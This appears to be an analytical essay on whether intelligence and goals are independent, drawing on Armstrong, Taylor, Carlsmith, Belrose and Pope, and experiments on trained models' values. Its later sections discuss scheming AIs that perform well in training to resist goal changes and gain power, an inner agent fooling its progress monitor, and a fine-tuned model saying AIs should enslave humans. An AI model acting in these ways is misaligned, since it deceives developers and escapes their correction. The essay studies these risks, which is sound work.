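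Most agents see only part of their world. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied how this affects the difficulty of finding the best policy. If the agent sees the whole state, known methods find the best policy in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They considered a polynomial-time method even less likely here than for the NP-complete problems, a large class for which nobody has found one. They also showed that, even after unlimited preparation, probably no efficient program could carry out the best policy.

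Some questions about planning over an unlimited number of steps have no general method of solution. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no program can determine, for every partially observed process, whether some policy achieves a given value. Planning is easier when only policies with short descriptions are considered, but it remains hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places even calculating one such policy's expected reward in a class between NP and PSPACE.

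These theorems concern the worst case over all worlds and rewards. They show that perfect planning is as unrealistic for a benevolent agent as for a paperclip maximizer, and people deal with partial observation every day by using plans that are good enough. But the theorems undermine the idea that a limited agent could be an unlimited one running more slowly.

### Goals too large for any machine

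Exhaustive search works for every utility function over complete histories, but for most of these functions, no agent with limited computation can do the same. With ten percepts and fifty steps, a policy must specify an action for about 10⁴⁹ different sequences of percepts. Writing down a typical policy would take about 4 × 10⁴⁹ bits, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. For each policy, there is a utility function that counts the steps at which the agent did what the policy prescribes. In a world where any percept can occur at any time, only that policy maximizes the function, so for almost all of these functions, no realistic machine could follow the best policy.

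This weakens the thesis only slightly, because a utility function that picks out a single policy takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does. Armstrong excludes goals that are too complex for the agent to store, so premise 5 needs to hold only for goals whose descriptions fit in the agent's memory.

### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), propose a standard for limited agents. They contrast it with *calculative rationality*, under which a program eventually gives the answer that would have been right when it started. A calculatively rational chess program chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program has *bounded optimality* if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment, with delays taken into account. In symbols, the best program is

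l\* = arg max V(l, M, E, u)

where l ranges over the programs that machine M can run, E is the environment, and V is the expected utility, under u, of running l on M. Russell and Subramanian assume that M can run only finitely many programs. A finite set of numbers always has a largest member, so a best program exists for every goal that gives each program a definite expected utility.

When computation is limited, the best program for one goal may be useless for another. Suppose a machine can do 100 units of computation before it has to act, and each plan it checks has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The best of n plans has an expected quality of n/(n + 1). A general planner that accepts any utility function might use 10 units per plan and check 10 plans, for an expected quality of 10/11, or about 0.91. A program written only for making paperclips might use 1 unit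 per plan and check 100, for an expected quality of about 0.99. A program only for making staples might do equally well at that goal. The general planner is not the best program for either goal, and neither specialized program can be given the other's goal.

The orthogonality thesis requires only that agents specialized for each goal exist, so it could be true even if no computationally limited agent had a replaceable utility function like AIXI's.

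Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is best. When two unlimited players repeat the prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The theorem concerns strategies, not goals, but it shows that a result about unlimited agents can fail for limited ones. Russell and Subramanian also suspect that simple designs that are correct in principle make poor starting points for bounded-optimal ones. They construct provably bounded-optimal programs only for a simple class of machines, with automated mail sorting as their example.

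### Armstrong's unlimited designer

Armstrong connects the two kinds of agent with a thought experiment about an agent like AIXI, which has impossible resources and some goal G. Its task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. It would use its vast intelligence to make the AI as effective as possible. Although the designer could never exist, its success would show that the AI it designs is possible.

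In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the designer finds l\* for the goal G. That program exists, but it may still perform badly. Suppose G is to open a safe with a random 30-digit code within a day. At one attempt per second, the best program makes 86,400 attempts and succeeds with a probability of about 10⁻²⁵, so the agent almost always fails even though the designer has chosen the best program. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show that a highly capable limited agent exists unless we already assume that high capability at G is possible within the limits.

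A designer who knew everything about our world could also produce an agent that succeeds without being intelligent, by calculating in advance which movements would open the safe and writing them into a short script. Armstrong's criterion for intelligence requires success in general situations, so the designer would have to aim for an agent that does well in many possible worlds, not just the actual one.

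An agent built to achieve a goal G also might not want G itself. A designer who wants paperclips will give the agent whatever motives lead to the most paperclips. If a love of tidy workshops made a limited agent produce more paperclips, the designer would give it that love. Similarly, natural selection favours survival and reproduction, but it has produced animals that dislike bitter tastes and enjoy sweet ones, not animals that calculate how many descendants they will have.

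If no highly capable agent with limited computation has the goal G, the obstacle must be in G itself or in the limits. The thought experiment rules out the explanation that nobody has been clever enough to design such an agent.

### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G:

- No efficient real-world algorithm can have the goal G.
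- A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources, and with the goal G, could not design one.
- A highly motivated human society could not design one, even with huge resources and a million years.
- A highly motivated society with great resources could not achieve G itself.
- No alien society could do so either.
- No pattern of reinforcement learning could train an efficient agent to follow G.
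- No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce one.

Armstrong says that, of these seven claims, the later ones all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. If they do follow from it, someone who gives the first claim a probability of 10% should give each of the others at least 10%, however extraordinary they sound.

Armstrong thinks the claim about what a society could achieve conflicts with everything we know about human nature, but that claim doesn't clearly follow from the first one. People can work very hard for something they want only as a means. Someone who denies the thesis could accept that a society under threat would make enormous numbers of paperclips, and still say that no efficient mind could want paperclips for their own sake. To rule this out, Armstrong needs to link pursuing something as a means to having it as a final goal.

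The list is most useful as a request for a counterexample. In the 2012 draft, Armstrong says that we can assume the thesis until somebody produces such a G, with strong arguments that it meets the conditions. The goal would have to be simple enough to store and achievable by people with a reason to pursue it, and opening the safe fails the second requirement.

### As tractable as the goal

According to Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, an agent need be no less tractable than its goal. On this view, if people could make paperclips well as a means of getting paid, an agent whose final goal is making paperclips can do at least as well.

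If checking a plan against the goal takes 1 unit of computation, the machine with 100 units can check 100 plans, and the best has an expected quality of 0.99. If each check takes 25 units, it can check only 4, and the expected best falls to 0.80. Counting paperclips might take 1 unit per check, and judging human welfare 25. The strong form allows for this difference, because an agent paid to pursue the welfare goal also has to spend 25 units on each check. The strong form would be false if wanting the goal for its own sake took extra computation. If the agent had to spend 50 units to avoid noticing that paperclips are pointless, it could check only 50 plans and would achieve 0.98, while the paid agent would achieve 0.99. If the welfare goal also required an extra 50 units, the agent could check only 2 plans and would achieve 0.67 instead of 0.80.

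Armstrong describes a way to build such an agent from one that works under threat. Someone with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task, and the gun doesn't change their intelligence. A programmer could put both the threatener and the threatened into one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards G and a human-level part that wants above all to avoid being punished or erased. If the measuring part uses 5 of the 100 units, the machine still checks 95 plans and loses almost nothing. The machine pursues G as reliably as its measuring part can recognize G. This supports the thesis for goals that are easy to measure, but a clever inner part might learn to fool the measuring part. Someone could also object that the only mind in the machine wants to survive, not to achieve G.

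Yudkowsky challenges opponents of the thesis to say which goals agents with limited computing power cannot have, and he uses research on self-modifying agents to make the challenge more specific. He reports that, as of early 2017, the most advanced designs for agents that can reason about and rewrite themselves needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If the time for a proposition of size n is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, it is about 4 billion steps for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁰ for n = 10. All the designs leave the utility function open. Someone who thinks every AI will come to value all sapient life must therefore claim that researchers can make these designs efficient for protecting sapient life but never for making paperclips.

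The most obvious difference between these two goals is that paperclips are probably much easier to recognize than the welfare of all sapient life, and this counts against the sceptic.

Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible minds adds less. In a space of minds described by a million bits, he says, the claim that some mind has a given property has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chances to be true. He admits that this works equally well for any property. But a huge number of candidates doesn't help if the property is impossible. For example, none of those minds can solve the halting problem for every program. The question here is whether a mind with limited computation can both want paperclips and be highly capable.

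### Values that don't separate from beliefs

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. She rejects both the view that a mind consists of a goal plus a separate ability to achieve it and the Diagonality Thesis, her name for the claim that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She holds that some parts of a mind are *oblique*, meaning that they depend on intelligence but are not fully determined by it.

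She begins with limited agents because she considers it meaningless to discuss intelligence without limits on reasoning. Maximizing expected utility is intractable in a complex world, so agents of low intelligence won't have tidy utility functions. Highly intelligent agents will tend towards them, because incoherent preferences are open to exploitation. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay for each exchange and end up with what it had at the start. Becoming more intelligent would therefore change its preferences. This makes incoherent goals hard to combine with high intelligence, but it doesn't favour one coherent goal over another, whether the goal is paperclips, staples or welfare.

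Taylor also shows that we can sometimes move a difference between agents from their values to their beliefs. In the workshop, machine A had equal chances of drawing good wire, which makes 4 clips, and bad wire, which makes 1. Suppose a second agent considers good wire twice as likely as bad but values each clip half as much in worlds where machine A draws good wire. It values machine A at ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 1 = 5/3 and machine B, which makes 2 clips in either case, at ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 2 = 4/3. These are two-thirds of the original values, 2.5 and 2, so both agents choose A. Taylor reasons that if beliefs depend on intelligence and we can exchange beliefs for values, then values probably depend on intelligence too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. As with a dogmatic prior, we may be unable to infer the agent's goal from its behaviour but can identify it from its program.

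Taylor's strongest model is *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The probabilities come from a market where programs bet on statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. If a statement can never be proved or disproved, its probability need not converge to any particular value, but it still changes with more reasoning as it becomes consistent with the others. Taylor suggests representing utility by a symbol in the same mathematical language. The agent's judgements about which outcomes have high utility would then shift as it thought longer, even though nobody had changed its goal and no proof determined the result.

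Whether further reasoning changes an agent's goal depends on how the goal is specified. If the designer leaves a term such as "welfare" for the agent to interpret, further reasoning may well change what the agent pursues. If the program calculates utility by a fixed procedure, such as counting blocks on a known grid, further reasoning can improve the agent's estimates of the count but doesn't change what it counts.

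Taylor also argues from the length of programs. She takes the strong form to imply that the shortest program for an agent is about as long as separate descriptions of its intelligence and its goal combined. But a goal adds less if it reuses concepts the mind already needs for thinking. For example, animals that can't do mathematics will not value mathematical beauty, but a mind built around mathematics could acquire that value with little extra code. The difference in length can have little effect on whether an agent can exist but a large effect on how likely it is to arise. Suppose the intelligence takes a million bits, and a goal adds 2,000 bits if it reuses existing concepts and 10,000 if it doesn't. The second agent is less than 1% longer than the first, so a machine that could store one could probably store the other. But if someone chose programs by tossing a coin for each bit, the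 first would be 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to come up.

Taylor mainly argues against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, though she also doubts the weak one. She grants that entities like paperclip maximizers seem possible and coherent. Her rough intuition is that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would mean independence, but she says it is unclear what question she is answering with this number. A commenter suspected the angle was closer to 60 degrees.

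### Knowing what to ignore

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen gives a more direct reason why a limited mind might need particular values. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can be played in 30⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10⁸⁸) ways, and the real world has no list of legal moves. A limited mind has to ignore almost everything and needs some way to select what deserves attention. In living things, he argues, values do this by drawing attention to food and danger and away from the background. If intelligence were separate from values, it would face the *frame problem*, the impossibility of checking every sequence of events that might matter.

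Heylighen imagines a paperclip maximizer trying to eliminate every obstacle to its plans, including termites, rust, lightning and burrowing rodents. It would also have to check how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust. He concludes that a utility function realistic enough for the physical world is physically uncomputable, and that a system forced to maximize one would be less creative and less intelligent.

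Exhaustive planning requires too large a search whatever the goal, but Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games. An agent with limited computation needs to filter what it considers, and it can do so according to its own goal. A chess program that counts a queen as 9 points concentrates on positions where it keeps its queen, but its goal is still to win. An engineer paid to make paperclips would notice rust that threatened the wire and ignore rust on a neighbour's gate, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same filter.

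A better version of the objection is that filters work best when the agent doesn't treat them only as means. An animal that spits out a bitter berry at once may outlive one that first calculates whether the berry is poisonous. Similarly, the best paperclip maker with limited computation might be a mind that also valued its own safety, novelty and order for their own sake. If so, the strong form would be false, because a pure paperclip maximizer would do worse than a more complicated mind paid to make paperclips. The weak form could still be true, since the pure maximizer might still be highly capable. Heylighen's examples show that evolved minds have many such values, but they don't show how much capability a mind would lose by treating the same filters as rules of thumb.

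### Philosophical ability

Armstrong uses *convergence* for the claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. He argues that a designer who wants G and can build a superintelligence would try to stop its goal from drifting, so convergence requires these attempts to fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the designer expects the drift.

A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that all minds above some level of ability might have the same goal. Perhaps a mind can improve itself past that level only if it has philosophical ability, meaning roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to state formally. Perhaps this ability also reliably leads a mind to conclude that one particular goal is right. The constructed agents are not counterexamples, because they have unlimited computation and so don't need this ability.

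Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should determine an agent's goals when nobody would say the same of mathematical ability. The commenter replied that the minds we know that can improve their own decision theory by philosophical reasoning also tend to choose their goals that way. A philosopher dislikes arbitrariness, and might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary.

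Another participant objected that an agent with a definite goal gains nothing by making that goal less arbitrary. The commenter answered that such an agent would not change its decision theory for philosophical reasons either, which might limit its power. The discussion turned to *Newcomb's problem*, in which a reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box contains $1,000. An agent that considers only what its choice can cause will take both boxes and usually get $1,000. If it learns about the game before the prediction, it has a reason to rewrite itself to take only the closed box, because it would then get more money. So it doesn't need philosophy to improve its decision theory. But the commenter pointed out that the rewritten agent would still be worse than one that had a better theory from the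 start, because it could not cooperate in the same way with agents that lived before the change.

However, an agent's builder could give it the better theory from the start, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't require a mind to have discovered its own methods. The objection is stronger if further progress depends on philosophical problems that no builder has solved. Even then, the agent might use philosophy to find better ways of making paperclips without applying it to the question of whether to make them. The objection depends on a mind being unable to keep these uses apart. The correlation among known minds is weak evidence for that, since the minds that do philosophy are all human. Armstrong conceded that nobody knows enough to rule the possibility out and claimed only that it is very unlikely. The commenter still thought it more likely than Armstrong did.

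### Goals that survive retraining

Large categories of goals may be out of reach even if the remaining ones don't converge. Armstrong calls this *incompleteness* and admits that his argument works less well against it. An example would be the view, which Yudkowsky attributes to Christiano, that only some goals are stable. The suggested reason is that a mind that keeps retraining its own parts can properly supervise only goals that are direct functions of its sensory data.

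Suppose each round of retraining preserves a goal with probability 0.999. After 1,000 rounds, the goal has only about a 37% chance of having survived. An agent that wants to maximize the number of paperclips on camera can compare each retrained part with the camera's count and correct any drift. But an agent that wants to fill the tray with real paperclips has no such direct check, because the part that judges what is really in the tray may itself have drifted.

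By Yudkowsky's own standard, this would count against orthogonality, and the exception would cover nearly every goal about the external world. But the evidence for the hypothesis is thin. It is reportedly not Christiano's leading hypothesis, and an agent might find indirect checks, such as comparing several independent ways of measuring what is in the tray. Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not support the hope that intelligent machines will become benevolent, because human welfare, like real paperclips, is not a direct function of sensory data.

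## From possible minds to likely minds

Even if a highly capable agent could exist for every tractable goal, we still wouldn't know which of these agents people will build. Marks (2024) makes this point with an example from evolution in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*. A species that works towards its own extinction is possible, but we shouldn't expect to find one, because natural selection is unlikely to produce it.

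### A thousand goals

Suppose there are exactly 1,000 final goals, ten of them good for people and 990 bad, and some highly capable agent could exist for each. Compare three ways of building an agent:

| Building process | Each favoured goal | Each other goal | Chance of a good goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads evenly over all 1,000 goals | none favoured | 0.1% | 1% |
| Puts 90% on the ten good goals | 9% | about 0.01% | 90% |
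| Puts 90% on ten bad goals | 9% | about 0.01% | about 0.1% |

The existence proof is sound for all three processes, and would be sound even for a process that never produced 900 of the goals, because none of its premises is about how agents are made.

Armstrong gets somewhat closer to practice by arguing that people who could build a human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals. They could copy a person's mind, including whatever goals that person had, or take an AI with the goals of a saint and reward it for increasingly saintly behaviour. They could also add random bugs to create new goals and then repair the damage to the AI's intelligence, or build an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to thwart somebody else's plans.

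If these methods work, people could build many kinds of strange minds, but that doesn't make such minds common. Armstrong remarks in a footnote that a niche goal would stop being niche if someone built an AI with that goal and made millions of copies. How common a goal is among AIs therefore depends on which systems people copy as well as which ones they design.

### Counting without a measure

Yudkowsky's argument from the size of the space of possible minds has the same limitation. It supports the possibility of minds that love humanity as much as that of minds that want paperclips, and Yudkowsky values it mainly for discouraging people from imagining an AI as a strange kind of person.

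To work out how likely each possible mind is, we would need to know how builders choose among them. If they chose each bit of a mind's program by tossing a coin, they would almost never get a working mind, just as random letters almost never make a novel. People do build AI systems that work, so they must be choosing in some other way.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, describes a common argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that only a tiny part of the space of goals is compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have a goal outside it.

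This reasoning relies on the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to all possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If making paperclips is one of 1,000 goals, it gets a probability of 0.1%. If we instead count 1,001 preferred lengths of paperclip as separate goals, there are 2,000 goals, and the probability that an agent wants some kind of paperclip rises to just over 50%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

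A count therefore gives a probability only when it comes with a *measure*, a rule for how much weight to give each possibility. For minds that people make, the relevant measure is how often the process of making them produces each kind. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who count the possible sequences of amino acids in a protein, find that hardly any work, and conclude that nobody could find a working protein by chance. But evolution keeps and modifies sequences that already work, so the proportion of all sequences that work doesn't tell us how likely evolution is to find one.

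### Carlsmith's counting argument

The best-known counting argument about AI concerns systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Developers train a neural network by making many small adjustments to its internal numbers, each intended to improve its performance. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether this process could produce a *schemer*, an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

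1. Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power, for example because it keeps the developers from changing the AI's goal.
2. Power is useful for a very wide range of long-term goals, so any of them could motivate scheming. An AI that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal, such as doing what its training rewards.
3. Among the goals that lead to good performance in training, there are therefore more that belong to schemers.
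4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith also gives a "hazy" version, which avoids step 4. Here he argues only that there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He finds this version more persuasive.

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks. Giving every possible goal equal weight would produce a much higher number. If one of 1,000 possible goals were the intended one and the other 999 all led to scheming, a schemer would be 99.9% likely.

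Carlsmith's estimate is lower because he also considers how training works. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect, which may harm its performance. Before an AI understands that it is in training, training pushes against any long-term goal that lowers its reward. Scheming may not protect the AI's goal either, because developers keep adjusting the network even while it performs well. He warns that counting arguments can go wrong by "neglecting the full power of the selection pressure" that training applies.

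### Networks that could have failed

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that has learned a general rule must give particular answers to new problems, while a network that has only memorized its training examples can answer them in any way. More networks are therefore of the second kind, so training should produce networks that memorize and fail to generalize.

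Belrose and Pope test this prediction against an experiment in which a network learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen uniformly at random from all those that fit the examples would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each new problem right. It would answer only about 5,000 of the remaining problems correctly, whereas the network learned to generalize.

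Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made networks that fail to generalize by rewarding them for bad answers outside the training examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new problems. Their weights were often very similar to those of networks found by ordinary training, yet ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new problems. Goldstein's networks are an existence proof for bad generalization, but they provide little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

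Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether and put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. They also argue that the known tendencies of neural networks make scheming less likely. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle clue that it can escape.

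TurnTrout, an alignment researcher who wrote a memo after reading a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, worried that campaigners in Washington were basing policy proposals on unsound counting arguments. But a failed counting argument leaves the probability of scheming open. Showing that it is low takes evidence about training, such as the tendencies they describe in the essay.

### Functions, programs and goals

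Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, replied that the parody makes the basic mathematical mistake of counting functions instead of the programs or network settings that produce them. A simple function can have far more programs that produce it than a complicated one.

In the addition experiment, storing the 992 training answers in a table takes about 14,200 bits. Suppose every program has 20,000 bits. A program that contains the table has about 5,800 bits left to determine its other answers, so there are roughly 2⁵⁸⁰⁰ such programs. If a general rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, the other 19,000 can be anything, because the program never uses them, so 2¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ programs add correctly. Counting programs therefore predicts that the network will generalize, whereas counting functions predicts the opposite.

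Belrose replied that the parody was meant to be unsound, and denied that program length is the right framework for neural networks. The dispute is about which measure describes training, so more careful counting can't settle it.

Even if Hubinger's measure is right, it doesn't settle whether schemers are likely. Suppose an AI's program stores its goal in 50 bits, and only one setting of those bits gives the intended goal. If every other setting produces a schemer that performs equally well in training, there are about 2⁵⁰ schemers for each AI with the intended goal. But if scheming slows the AI down enough to reduce its reward, training may eliminate nearly all the schemers. How likely schemers are therefore depends on facts about training that we have to assume when we count them.

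A defender of the hazy version can also say that we sometimes have to estimate a probability while knowing very little. Suppose a stranger leaves a library with one book, and the library has 9,000 novels and 100 cookbooks. A novel seems a good guess. Finding out that last week the stranger chose the only harp concert in a town showing a hundred films would show us that counting can fail, but it wouldn't give us much reason to guess a cookbook instead. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize doesn't by itself show that training avoids schemers. This seems a fair defence of taking scheming seriously, but the estimate should change quickly once we know more about which kinds of minds training favours.

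Belrose and Pope also question whether trained networks have goals that we can count. An agent like AIXI has what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", a part that a designer can change while the rest of the system keeps working. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce one, because a planner that can serve any goal has to keep information and methods that its present goal doesn't need. They prefer to treat goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour and to predict those patterns from the training data.

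This is a good reason not to picture training as filling an empty slot with a randomly chosen goal, but a weaker reason to think that trained systems can't pursue unwanted goals. If a woman books a flight to visit her sister, her goal explains what she does, even though nobody could replace it with another by changing one part of her brain.

### Accepting the logical thesis and denying the practical one

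Armstrong regards the thesis as mainly a warning to the teams that build the first advanced AIs. They might fail to give an AI the goal they intended, or succeed and then discover that the goal wasn't what they wanted.

His 2012 draft goes further by including a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which says that, as far as we know now, if we could build superintelligent AIs at all, we could build them with more or less any goal. Armstrong expected this version to narrow as people learned how AI would work and what designers would want from it. He thought the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed" in practice by the time the first AIs were about to be built, and that those AIs would probably have either the goals their designers wanted or particular unwanted goals that resulted from identifiable mistakes.

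In the 1,000-goal model, this corresponds to starting without knowing which building process people will use and then finding out. Not knowing the process at first doesn't justify giving each goal a probability of 0.1%, because that would apply the principle of indifference again. Armstrong avoids assigning equal probabilities by describing what people could build, as far as anyone knows. The published paper omits the Bayesian version.

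In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips but rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the orthogonality thesis. He compares such a machine to a person with an IQ of 180 who has mastered philosophy and science but cares mostly about heroin. Such people exist, but he thinks separating intelligence from goals so completely usually takes some effort. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" because orthogonal lines meet at 90 degrees and he thinks the angle between intelligence and goals is smaller.

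Aaronson's main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, for instance by contributing to the abolition of slavery. He argues that if the practical thesis were true, we couldn't regard knowledge as a means of moral improvement. He also describes the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis, in which the more moral side attracted better scientists and won partly for that reason. He says that most of the Nazis with prestigious professorships were second-rate, and names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as rare exceptions.

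Armstrong reads the history of science differently, listing brilliant people whose ethics ranged from the humanitarian Charles Darwin through the amoral Wernher von Braun to the vindictive Isaac Newton. Neither his list nor Aaronson's is a random sample, and both contain only humans. Education may improve people because they begin with sympathy for others, which knowledge can then extend. If so, it is consistent to believe that education makes people better but would make a paperclip maximizer only better informed. Aaronson's examples do support the claim that intelligence and goals can be correlated in minds that start out like ours.

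Some moral realists doubt the practical thesis for another reason. We can imagine a mind that rejects evolution but reasons brilliantly about everything else, yet we would still expect an extremely intelligent mind to accept evolution. Perhaps we should also expect it to discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. Other moral realists reply that reasoning makes a set of values more coherent, but that many incompatible sets are equally coherent. A mind's final values would then depend on its initial values, and therefore on how people made it.

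### Values that training has produced

Evidence about how agents are actually built has to come from trained systems. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to seek the coin. Training had first produced the wrong goal, but that goal was simple and predictable, and a small change in the data corrected it.

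In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for something like utility functions in large language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of them, and fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models made more consistent choices. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the preferences tested formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The fitted utilities also became more alike as models became more capable. Some of these utilities were presumably not what developers intended. For instance, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

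Similar training could explain these similar values, even if intelligence doesn't lead to particular values. Large models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and their developers reward many of the same kinds of answer. The questions also forced a choice even when a model valued two lives equally, so a slight habit of wording could look like a moral preference. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in the same year that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with the format of the question.

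Another experiment from 2025 found less agreement between models. Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another, such as fairness against profit, and gave them to twelve leading models from four companies. The responses differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. The researchers chose requests likely to be difficult, so the proportion doesn't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. The result still suggests that current training leaves room for different values in models of similar ability.

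Jan Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's apparent values by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. Fine-tuning didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Since 6,000 examples are a tiny addition to what the model had already learned, its knowledge of the world probably changed much less than its answers about values.

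These experiments provide some of the information about the building process that the existence proof lacks, at least for current methods. But answers to hypothetical questions may not reveal what a system would pursue over months of independent action, and none of these models was superintelligent. Even perfect agreement among trained models wouldn't refute the logical thesis, because a process can always produce agents with the same goal while agents with the other 999 remain possible.

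The same gap between present and future models affects predictions of disaster. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the claim by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that current training methods would give powerful AIs preferences very different from ours. It objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could test. Studies like these could help test such a theory, but only if it predicts in advance which values training will produce.

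### What the proof adds to an estimate of risk

Some people hope that a law of minds will protect us, so that nothing highly intelligent could have a goal that is terrible for humans. Their estimate of the chance that a powerful AI will have such a goal is then

P(bad goal) = P(no such law) × P(bad goal | no such law)

Suppose two people both give the law a probability of 90%. Without it, the first thinks training would produce a bad goal 5% of the time, and the second thinks 60%. Their overall estimates of the chance of a bad goal are therefore 0.5% and 6%. If an argument convinces both that the law is false, their estimates rise to 5% and 60%. These new figures come entirely from what each person already believed about training.

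Someone who applies the law only to minds with limited resources, or only to minds that people train, won't change their estimate because of the constructed agents. That would take arguments about limited agents or evidence from trained ones.

An estimate of catastrophic risk also needs the probability that people build an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the probability that they fail to stop it. Cooper worries that readers misled by the name "orthogonality" may conclude that safe AI is extremely unlikely. The existence proof supports neither that conclusion nor its opposite. Armstrong advises that there are no shortcuts, so anyone who wants to know what an AI will do has to work out its goals directly or find a way to program them in.
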